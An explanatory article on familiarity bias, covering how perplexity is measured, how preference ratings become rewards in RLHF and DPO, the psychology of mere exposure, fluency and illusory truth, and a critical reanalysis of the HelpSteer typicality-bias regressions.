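# Familiarity bias: how human raters and AI judges favor predictable text, and what that does to training

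## How predictability is measured and how ratings become a training signal

Familiarity bias is the tendency to rate a text higher because it is more predictable than an alternative that is at least as good. Researchers have reported it in people and in language models that grade text. Companies train chatbots on such ratings, so the bias can make what chatbots write more predictable.

A model asked for a joke about coffee could tell many acceptable ones, such as one about a latte in therapy. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked five times and tells the same joke each time, about a coffee that went to the police because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that a trained model concentrates on a few outputs when many would be acceptable. The paper attributes part of it to the human raters whose choices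 steered the training. Testing that claim requires a measure of how predictable a text is and an account of how ratings change a model.

### Surprise, perplexity and the reader model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. It is 0 for a token the model was certain of and falls further below 0 the less likely the token was. Without its minus sign, the same number measures surprise. Perplexity is the average surprise per token, put back through the exponential function:

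$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ the probability of the $i$-th. Three invented texts show how it behaves (the logarithms are natural ones):

| Text | Token probabilities | Total log-probability | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .5, .5, .25, .25 | −4.16 | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| B | .5, .1, .05, .25 | −7.38 | 1.84 | 6.32 |
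| C | eight tokens at .5 each | −5.55 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Text A's perplexity of 2.83 means that it was about as hard to predict as a text in which every token is one of 2.83 equally likely candidates. Text B differs from A in only two tokens, which have probabilities of .1 and .05 instead of .5 and .25, but its perplexity is more than twice as high.

Text C shows why the total log-probability and the per-token average can disagree. Every further token makes the total more negative, so C as a whole is less probable than A, although each of its tokens is at least as easy to predict. The total therefore reflects length as well as predictability, which is a problem because raters often prefer longer text too. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) uses the total. Zhang and colleagues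 use per-token values, and *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) uses perplexity, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly.

A text's perplexity depends on both the text and the reader model, which is the language model whose probabilities go into the formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. After the question "What is the capital of France?", a model trained only on web text may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. A model also trained as an assistant answers that it is Paris. That answer therefore has lower perplexity under the assistant model than under the web-text model.

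The right reader model depends on whose familiarity is being measured, and researchers often cannot get the one they want. Stureborg and colleagues studied grades from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but measured perplexity with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the closest match. Ohi and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 as a grader, but OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities they needed, so they used Llama-2-13B, a smaller model from Meta, instead. If a substitute model's errors are random, they will more often obscure a real link between predictability and grades than create a false one. No matching model exists for human raters. Zhang and colleagues used two large base models (models pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant), reasoning that a model fitted to an enormous body of human writing has learned what is typical of it. They used two so that the result would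 not depend on the quirks of one.

Predictability also depends on what comes before the text. Ohi and colleagues compute the probability of an output given its input and a description of the task, whereas Stureborg and colleagues describe computing perplexity on the text of a summary. This difference can matter, because a summary full of rare names is surprising by itself but much less so after the article that contains them. Ohi and colleagues also point out that two sentences with the same meaning can differ in probability merely because of word order.

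### From a rating to a trained model

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in several stages, together called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of each token in those answers. According to Lambert, the loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt tokens. The model learns by imitation at this stage, and nobody compares answers. Imitation can still narrow what a model writes, but it doesn't always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as outputs that resemble one another more, on average, than the target texts do. It reports that a fine-tuned model's outputs can be either less or more varied than the target texts, depending on the model and the dataset.

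Ratings enter with preference training. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose recipe Lambert treats as the foundation of the modern ones, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four breaks down into six pairs and a ranking of nine into 36, each with a winner and a loser. To turn wins into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for pairwise contests that gives every response $A$ a score $r_A$ and sets

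$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

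The reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores for responses no human has seen. Developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs a single number. For each labeled pair, training minimizes

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which is small when the winner already has the higher score and large when the loser does. A lead of 1 for the right response costs 0.31, and the same lead for the wrong one costs 1.31.

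A preference label records which response won but not why. Suppose two jokes are equally funny and raters pick the more familiar one 60 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry score gap that fits those choices is $\log(60/40)$, about 0.41, and a reward model that learns this gap has fit the data correctly. The gap would be the same if raters had picked that joke 60 times in 100 because it was funnier.

Next, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

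$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the model in training, take the log-probability of each under that model, subtract its log-probability under the starting model, and average the differences. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Developers use this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained to maximize its scores without restraint can drift into repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or nonsense. Lambert reports that most implementations still include a KL penalty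 as of 2026.

This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. Writing $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a response, the best possible trained model gives each response the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

so training amounts to reweighting what the starting model already did. If one response scores higher than another by exactly $\beta$, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Halve $\beta$ and the same difference in reward multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Small differences in reward can therefore matter a good deal when the penalty is weak. Zhang and colleagues insert a reward that itself rises with predictability and get back a sharpened copy of the starting distribution.

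In that argument, Zhang and colleagues use the base model as both the reader model and the starting model, which simplifies the algebra. According to Lambert, however, the starting model in the penalty is in practice most often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. That model may assign an answer a different probability than the base model does.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It is designed to reach the same optimum as the objective above, using $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability as the reward. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while a variant named SimPO averages them.

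Preference training is now one of several training stages. Current methods also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Raters' taste has little influence on such rewards, but jokes and stories cannot be checked this way.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model prompted to score a text or to choose the better of two. To compare two answers, the judge receives instructions, the question and both answers in one prompt, much as a human labeler would, and returns a verdict. A well-known judge prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, accuracy and creativity among its criteria. The judge is instructed to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but the prompt contains no warning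 about familiar wording. Other judges give grades. Stureborg and colleagues had theirs return a whole number from 1 to 10 followed by a rationale. Ohi and colleagues averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it.

Developers use the verdicts to label training pairs or to score benchmarks. Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now take their labels from a strong language model, among them UltraFeedback and the preference data for the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use AI judges. A judge's bias affects which model looks best on a benchmark, and a model trained on the judge's labels can learn that bias. If similar judges label the training data and score the benchmark, the model may well score higher because it learned their bias.

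As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI-generated preference data as less noisy but more biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve human annotators' preference for conventional responses. The research on familiarity disputes Lambert's description of human data as low in bias.

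### When a preference is a bias

Predictable text may get higher ratings because it is better written. Garbled grammar, for example, is both bad writing and hard for a reader model to predict, so a competent rater with no preference for familiar text would still tend to rate low-perplexity text higher. A correlation between predictability and ratings therefore establishes a preference for predictable text, but the bias is only the part of that preference that remains between texts of equal quality.

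Stureborg and colleagues reported the average perplexity of machine-written news summaries at each coherence grade given by human experts and by GPT-4. For the experts, the average fell from 7.03 at the lowest grade to 6.36 at the highest, so they somewhat favored more predictable summaries, presumably for good reasons. For GPT-4, it fell from 8.15 at a grade of 2 (it gave no 1s) to 5.34 at a grade of 5, a drop about four times as large. If the experts' grades track quality, the extra drop for GPT-4 looks like bias.

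Ohi and colleagues build that comparison into their definition. They bring the judge's and human scores to the same mean and range, subtract the human score from the judge's, then compute the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. A value of 0 means no bias, and a value of 1 means that the more probable a text is, the more the judge overrates it, without exception. Because the method takes human scores as the standard of quality, it can't detect a preference for familiar text that the judge shares with the human raters, since the subtraction cancels it out.

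That standard is unavailable for a study of human raters. Zhang and colleagues instead compare responses to the same prompt that have equal correctness ratings, and test whether the more predictable one is rated more helpful. Their typicality weight, $\alpha$, measures how strongly predictability is associated with higher helpfulness ratings. But two correct answers can still differ in clarity or organization, and clear writing is probably more predictable, so this comparison may count some merit as bias. Every study in this literature has to use some substitute for quality, and much of the disagreement over results is about how far to trust that substitute.

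Researchers have given the effect three names since 2024. Ohi and colleagues introduced "likelihood bias" for AI judges in February of that year. In May, Stureborg and colleagues used "familiarity bias" for the effect in AI judges, citing the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1968 that people come to like things through mere exposure to them. They presented it as a broader form of "self-enhancement bias", the earlier name for a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced "typicality bias" for the effect in the human annotators who produce preference data.

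## Why readers favor familiar text, and where the preference stops

Three lines of research in psychology could explain why human raters favor familiar text. One is Zajonc's work on mere exposure. The other two study how easily people take something in and how much they believe statements they have encountered before. Many of the classic experiments used invented words, shapes or faces, so applying them to a person comparing two long answers takes some care.

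### Repetition and liking

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, had 72 people read invented seven-letter words aloud from cards. Each person saw some of the words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad each meaning was. They also rated two words they had never seen. Each word appeared at every frequency for some participants, so the result could not come from some words sounding more pleasant than others. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. Zajonc found the same effect for 11 of 12 Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and for 9 of 12 yearbook photographs of men.

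Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the first few exposures raised them the most. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. A reader may have already seen such a word a thousand times, and ten more exposures add only about 1% to that total.

The same reasoning limits how far the experiments apply to annotators, who know nearly all the words in both answers. The answers differ in phrasing, structure and ideas. An annotator may have seen one phrase thousands of times and another never, which is a large difference even on a logarithmic scale, but Zajonc's experiments did not test phrases.

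He also had correlational evidence about real words. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 of the pairs, the word most students preferred was also the more common one. Across 555 adjectives, the correlation between favorability and the logarithm of word frequency was .83. But people may write "good" five times as often as "bad" because they like writing about good things. In studies that use a reader model, cheerful text may be more predictable than gloomy text for the same reason, so a rater who picks the cheerful answer may be responding to its content rather than its predictability.

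Later findings on the strength of the effect are mixed. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of the first two decades of studies put the average correlation between exposure and liking at .26, a moderate effect. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces a varying number of times and then rated 48 faces for how much they would like the person. All four experiments produced substantial evidence against any effect of repetition. Chow's team suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone, in which case songs and pictures could still show the effect. They also said the effect may be weaker than the early studies implied.

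### Ease of processing

Repetition makes a thing easier to recognize. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue that people like repeated things because of this ease, which psychologists call processing fluency. If they are right, anything else that makes an object easier to process should also make people like it more, even if they have never seen it before.

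In one experiment, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the object, people recognized the picture faster and liked it more. In another experiment, people judged how pretty circles were when they stood out strongly or weakly from the background. People found high-contrast circles prettier when the circles appeared briefly, but not when they stayed on screen for 10 seconds, which is long enough to see even a faint circle easily. The contrast levels were the same at every duration, so contrast alone cannot explain the preference.

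Reber and colleagues review two more experiments that come closer to predictability as a language model measures it. Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed people a word and then a picture. People liked pictures more after a related word, such as "key" before a picture of a lock, than after an unrelated word, and they liked pictures most when the word named the object. The word had made the picture easier to anticipate, much as a prompt makes some answers more probable. Gordon and Holyoak had people study strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules. Afterwards, people liked new strings that followed the rules more than new strings that broke them. Because the strings were new, earlier exposure to them cannot explain the preference. People had picked up regularities from the examples they studied, and a language model's probabilities also summarize regularities in past text.

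Winkielman and Fazendeiro also tested how people interpret the pleasant feeling that ease produces. They played background music and told some participants that it might influence how they felt about the pictures. Those participants no longer preferred the easy pictures. Others, who were told that the music might influence how easily things came to mind, still preferred them. People seem to treat a good feeling as information about the object unless they have another explanation for it. An annotator who finds one answer pleasant to read usually has no other explanation, and so probably attributes the feeling to the answer.

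Some of that credit is deserved, because a reader can reasonably ask that an explanation be easy to follow, whereas a circle's contrast doesn't affect its worth. Long answers also contain facts and arguments, and Reber and colleagues expect that meaning can override ease, as when a clearer picture of something disgusting makes it more disgusting. Ease therefore probably influences a comparison most when the two answers are close in substance.

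### Repetition and belief

The third line of research used sentences from the start. In the standard experiment, which Hasher and colleagues introduced in 1977, people read a series of statements and later judge whether those statements and some new ones are true. They believe the repeated statements more, which is known as the illusory truth effect (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025). A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), although many of the older papers report too little to calculate an effect size without strong assumptions. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) draws on 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

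Knowledge only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024) reports that repetition raises belief even in claims that are implausible or contradict what people already know. Ease of reading appears to contribute. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions, some of which they had seen before. They read the repeated questions faster and also leaned toward responding "true".

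This effect probably carries over to annotation better than the mere exposure effect does, since annotators judge written claims and often have to say whether an answer is correct. It is also larger when people judge a mix of repeated and new statements than when all the statements are repeated, and comparing a commonplace answer with an unusual one is similar to judging such a mix. The main difference is that the experimenters supplied the repetition, usually of the exact wording, whereas an annotator's familiarity with a claim comes from years of reading.

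If the effect does carry over, correctness ratings are an imperfect control for quality. *Verbalized Sampling* compares answers that raters judged equally correct. If a familiar answer seems truer than it is, raters would score it too high on correctness, and it would be matched with answers that are more accurate. The comparison would then miss any bias already present in the correctness ratings.

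### When familiarity stops helping

People also get bored. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that liking follows an inverted U, rising with complexity up to an optimum level of arousal and then falling. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty* describes the support for this as mixed. The theory cannot predict where the peak will be, and there are signs that the curve for images straightens once researchers control for familiarity.

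Reber and colleagues try to explain the curve by fluency. When an object is very simple, the viewer can see why it is easy to process and doesn't like it more for that. When a somewhat more complex object turns out to be easy, the viewer is pleasantly surprised. Past some point, complexity makes the object hard to process and the pleasure disappears. This account would fit a reader who finds a string of clichés dull and enjoys a difficult idea put plainly, though Reber and colleagues say that the evidence on such complications is often sparse.

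Repetition has a similar curve. Sluckin (1983) suggested that liking rises only at fairly low levels of exposure and declines at higher ones. A 2017 meta-analysis, which fitted 268 curves from 81 articles, found this pattern for visual material but not for sounds. *Headlines win elections* reports that about 10 presentations reliably produce an effect, and that for certain kinds of stimuli the effect can reverse, especially at 30 or more. In a study by Van den Bergh and Vrana, cited by Reber and colleagues, liking rose up to nine exposures. By 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was inconspicuous but fallen if it was obvious. In *When twice is better than once*, people liked repeated items more only when other items came between the repetitions.

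These curves suggest one reason annotators and users could disagree. An annotator usually sees a response once and may like its familiar form. Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees the same phrases dozens of times and notices the repetition. The coffee joke might well win a comparison on first reading and still annoy someone who hears it for the fifth time. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments was rating chatbots, but it would explain how a model could score well with raters and seem monotonous to its users.

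Training also changes what people find familiar. Reber and colleagues report that people without art training tend to prefer simple and symmetric designs, while people with training prefer complex and asymmetric ones. In music, novices prefer typical chord progressions and experts do not. Reber and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may find complex work easy because they have seen so much of it, and so follow their sense of ease just as novices do. Or they may judge by ideas and standards of taste, and mark down simple work despite enjoying it. But in one experiment from *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people preferred portraits that were easy to process, and expertise had no significant influence. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of expertise.

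If the first explanation holds for writing too, we would need different reader models for a poetry editor and a casual reader. A rhyme that reassures the casual reader would seem stale to the editor, and a model fitted to a broad sample of text would presumably match the casual reader better. Preference data would then depend partly on which of them the company hired as raters.

### The likelihood trap

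In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, mostly at Google, directly measured how the rated quality of machine-written text changes with its probability. They prompted the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the openings of news articles and selected 100 continuations across a wide range of log-probabilities. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test then rated each continuation, given its prompt, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

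At first, the quality of the continuations rose with their probability. The least probable were gibberish, such as a string of broken names and symbols with a log-probability of −229, while a sensible continuation of the same prompt had −86. Once the total log-probability rose above −58.09, quality fell. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues called this the likelihood trap. If the 100 continuations were 30 tokens long, as in the paper's other experiments, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Many of the continuations above that point repeated themselves in loops. One, at −14, finished its sentence about the Atlanta Falcons and then repeated the prompt.

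The experiment is weak evidence for a familiarity bias. Much of the rising part of the curve compares nonsense with sense, which is a difference in quality. The falling part doesn't refute the bias either. A model can easily predict a copied passage because the original is a few lines above it, not because the passage is typical of human writing. Fewer than 0.5% of the samples drawn from the model were past the turning point. The published curve has only about 20 points, each an average of five sentences. Agreement among raters was also modest, at about 0.20 for pairs of continuations from the main study, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

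Two follow-up results suggest that probability explains only part of what raters prefer. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues built a sampling method that favored continuations that were probable as a whole and discarded any past the turning point. Raters liked its output less than that of every standard method in the study that also favors probable text, partly because the fixed cutoff removed nearly half of the samples for some prompts. In a second test, raters compared pairs of continuations with the same total log-probability, one from plain sampling and the other from a common method that makes likely tokens more likely at every step. They clearly preferred the second, although the two were equally predictable by the measure that studies of familiarity bias rely on.

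The figure of −58.09 is specific to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and to short continuations of news prompts. A modern assistant's most probable answer isn't necessarily a repetitive loop. If a model has collapsed onto one well-formed joke, that joke is highly probable and still readable, and the likelihood trap gives no reason to expect a rater who sees it once to mark it down.

### How the conditions of rating may matter

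Annotators often have to choose quickly and may have no way to say that they don't know. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the resulting labels are not real preferences. They cite decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, and the distribution of answers changed dramatically when "I don't know" was an option. In other studies, people did form a preference, but they formed it on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators have real preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are concerned about ambiguous and value-laden questions.

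They also examined two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the annotators with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise would tend to cancel out, so a shift that large suggests that the inconsistent answers were biased in a particular direction, though not necessarily toward familiar wording.

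A forced choice could still produce such a lean. For example, an annotator might compare 100 pairs of equally good jokes and have a real preference in 60 of them, split evenly between the more familiar joke and the less familiar one. In the other 40, the annotator has no preference but must choose, and picks whichever joke reads more easily. If that is the familiar one 30 times, the familiar joke wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, the same split that gave a reward gap of 0.41 in the earlier example. If the annotator could answer "unsure" and did so for those 40 pairs, the count would be 30 to 30 and there would be no gap. These numbers are invented, and whether annotators break ties this way is an empirical question.

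Contrast stopped affecting judgments of circles once people had 10 seconds to look, so raters with time to study both answers might rely less on how smoothly they read. But people can see everything in a circle within 10 seconds, while a long answer can take minutes to check, and an annotator who skims it may judge it like someone who saw the circle for an instant. Asking annotators to justify each choice might also weaken the influence of ease, but it could make their choices worse. Reber and colleagues discuss a study by Wilson and colleagues in which people who had to explain why they liked a poster were less pleased with the one they chose once they had it at home.

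Screening out inconsistent annotators may not help much with this bias. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 113 and 430 people, in five sessions over 33 days. Repetition made statements seem truer to some people much more than to others, and the difference was stable enough to look like a personal trait. If a taste for familiar wording is equally stable, an annotator who has it will give the same answer every time and pass a consistency test.

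## Predictability in human preference datasets

Psychology gives reasons to expect a familiarity bias in annotators, but it does not tell us how large the bias would be in the data that developers train on. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate its size. They start from an equation for the reward implied by a rater's choices:

$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response does its task, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a base model assigns to the response given the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If the typicality weight $\alpha$ is zero, raters respond only to quality. If it is positive, the more predictable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

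Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the log-odds that response $A$ beats response $B$:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \big[r_{\text{true}}(A) - r_{\text{true}}(B)\big] + \alpha\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(A) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(B)\big]$$

The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. If $A$ and $B$ are equally good, the first bracket is also zero, and $\alpha$ is the slope of the log-odds against the difference in log-probability. Finding pairs of equally good responses is the hard part.

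### The HelpSteer regressions

HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, contains prompts and machine-written responses that annotators rated on several qualities, including correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the measure of true quality and helpfulness as the reward. From the training set they formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and GLM 4.5 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They used these in a logistic regression to predict which response in each pair was rated more helpful. They also fitted the regression to all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness as a predictor.

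| Reader model | Pairs | $\alpha$ (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability from −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.569 (0.073) | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.649 (0.072) | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | all 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.456 (0.048) | 1.80 | 28 points |
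| GLM 4.5 | all 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.489 (0.048) | 1.83 | 29 points |

Halving a response's perplexity raises its average log-probability by log 2, or 0.69. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, that raises its log-odds of winning by 0.57 × 0.69, or 0.39. So if two responses have the same correctness rating and one has half the perplexity of the other, the regression predicts that the more predictable one wins about 60% of the time. That is nearly the same split as in the invented example of the two equally funny jokes.

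The odds ratio expresses the same slope per standard deviation of the difference in predictability between the two responses. When both are equally predictable, each has a 50% chance of winning. A response one standard deviation more predictable than its rival has odds of 1.42 to 1, a win probability of 1.42/2.42, or 58.7%. A response one standard deviation less predictable has a win probability of 1/2.42, or 41.3%. The difference between these probabilities is the reported 17 points. Zhang and colleagues give the 17 points right after the odds ratio, as if both described the same change, but the odds ratio is for a change of one standard deviation and the 17 points are for a change of two.

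The regression on all pairs has a smaller $\alpha$ but a larger odds ratio because $\alpha$ is the effect of one unit of average log-probability, whereas the odds ratio is the effect of one standard deviation, and the standard deviations differ. Since the odds ratio equals $\exp(\alpha \times \text{SD})$, dividing its logarithm by $\alpha$ gives the standard deviation. For Llama, this is 0.62 among the pairs with equal correctness and 1.29 among all pairs, presumably because pairs in which one response is wrong or garbled also differ more in predictability. In the full set, $\alpha$ is a fifth smaller but the standard deviation is twice as large, so their product is larger. $\alpha$ is the better number for comparing how strongly raters respond to predictability, because the odds ratio also depends on how varied the responses in a dataset are.

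If the differences in predictability follow a bell curve, an odds ratio of 1.42 means that raters preferred the more predictable response in about 57% of the pairs with equal correctness. In a blog post about the work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that annotators consistently prefer familiar text over "equally valid but less typical alternatives". The average tendency is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the p-values are below 10⁻¹⁴ even with standard errors that allow for related pairs. But raters still favored the less predictable response in about 43% of pairs.

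Zhang and colleagues reported the same regression figures in their submission to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as in the preprint they last revised on October 10, 2025. They make the same claim about preference data in their abstract for ICML 2026, another conference, but don't give the figures there.

One limitation is that the regression excludes pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, because it predicts which response was rated higher. Such ties are probably common among responses that are equally correct. If 60 of 100 equally correct pairs were tied on helpfulness, a 57% win rate in the other 40 would mean about 23 wins for the more predictable response and 17 for the less predictable one. The HelpSteer ratings can't show which response annotators would pick in the 60 tied pairs if they had to choose, although a preference for familiar text should matter most there.

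The regression's $\alpha$ is also on a different scale from the one in the reward equation, because the equation uses the log-probability of the whole response and the regression uses the average per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a difference of 0.62 per token is a difference of 124 in total. To predict the same win probability from the totals, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and it would be different again for responses of another length. The effect of the bias on a trained model depends on $\alpha$ in the equation's units, so 0.57 cannot be used directly to calculate that effect.

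### Preference rates in four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues then looked at four widely used preference datasets. Most of these lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, so the same regression was not possible. Instead, they sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred response was also the more probable one under a base model. They call this share the typicality bias rate, and it would be 50% if preferences had nothing to do with predictability. They repeated the count with five base models, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Reading the bars of their chart in the order of its legend gives these rates:

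| Dataset | Source of the labels | Range across five base models | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR | people | 51.6–56.4% | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer-v2 | people | 56.2–60.8% | 58.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% | 58.8% |
| Skywork Preference | hybrid | 58.8–61.7% | 59.9% |

According to the paper's text, the rates consistently exceed chance by 4 to 12 percentage points. The chart matches the upper figure but not the lower one. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, the two smallest base models gave rates only 2.4 and 1.6 points above chance. The margin of error for a sample of 2,500 pairs is about plus or minus 2 points, so the lowest rate, 51.6%, is compatible with no preference. The other 19 rates are all clearly above 50%, but they aren't independent, because each dataset contributes one set of choices and the base models are alternative measures of the same texts.

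GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so its rates are evidence about an AI judge, even though the chart's caption presents all the results as a bias in human preference data. Zhang and colleagues describe Skywork's labels as hybrid, so it is impossible to say how much of its rate is due to people. The human-labeled sets are TL;DR, with rates of about 52% to 56%, and HelpSteer-v2, with about 56% to 61%. HelpSteer-v2 is the successor to the dataset used in the regressions, so TL;DR is the only human-labeled set from a different source, and it has the weakest result.

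These rates are also weaker evidence of bias than the regressions, because they don't control for quality. Raters with no familiarity bias would probably also produce a rate above 50% by preferring better writing. If a dataset pools responses from strong and weak models, for example, the strong models' responses may well be both better and more predictable. The rates also give every pair equal weight, whether the difference in probability is trivial or huge.

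The appendix doesn't specify whether this test used total or per-token probabilities, which could matter a good deal. With totals, shorter responses would tend to count as more predictable. A preference for longer responses would then lower the rate, so the rates could understate the link between predictability and preference. With per-token averages, length might raise the rate instead.

Zhang and colleagues point out that larger base models tend to show higher rates. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model has the higher rate in seven of eight comparisons and the same rate in the other. The pattern is weaker across families, since Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models, has the highest rate on both HelpSteer-v2 and Skywork. Larger models may better measure what readers find familiar, which would make a real familiarity bias easier to detect. But they are also better at predicting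 coherent text, so the rate could rise with model size even if raters responded only to coherence.

### What a correctness rating leaves out

The pairs with equal correctness ratings are better evidence because they hold one aspect of quality fixed. Other aspects, such as clarity and completeness, can still vary within a pair, and they distort the estimate if they correlate with predictability.

To see why this matters, let $q$ be all the quality that the correctness rating misses, scaled so that one point of $q$ adds 1 to the log-odds of winning. Suppose that $q$ rises by $\kappa$, on average, for each unit of average log-probability. Then the regression estimates approximately

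$$\hat{\alpha} \approx \alpha + \kappa$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.3, then 0.27 of the estimated 0.57 is bias and the rest is merit. If $\kappa$ is 0.57, there is no bias. The regression output is the same in both cases. The tiny p-values don't distinguish them, since more data only makes the estimate of the sum more precise.

Raters' well-known preference for long answers and lists shows how this can happen. The numbers, line breaks and repeated openings in a list are easy to predict. Suppose a hypothetical answer has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 1.5 per token. Laying it out as a list might add 20 formatting tokens with a surprise of 0.1 each. The total surprise would rise from 150 to 152, but the average would fall from 1.5 to 1.27. That drop is more than a third of a standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness, even though the words are the same. If raters then choose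 the list because it is easier to scan, the regression attributes their choice to predictability. Longer answers may have a similar advantage, because a model has more context for predicting the later tokens.

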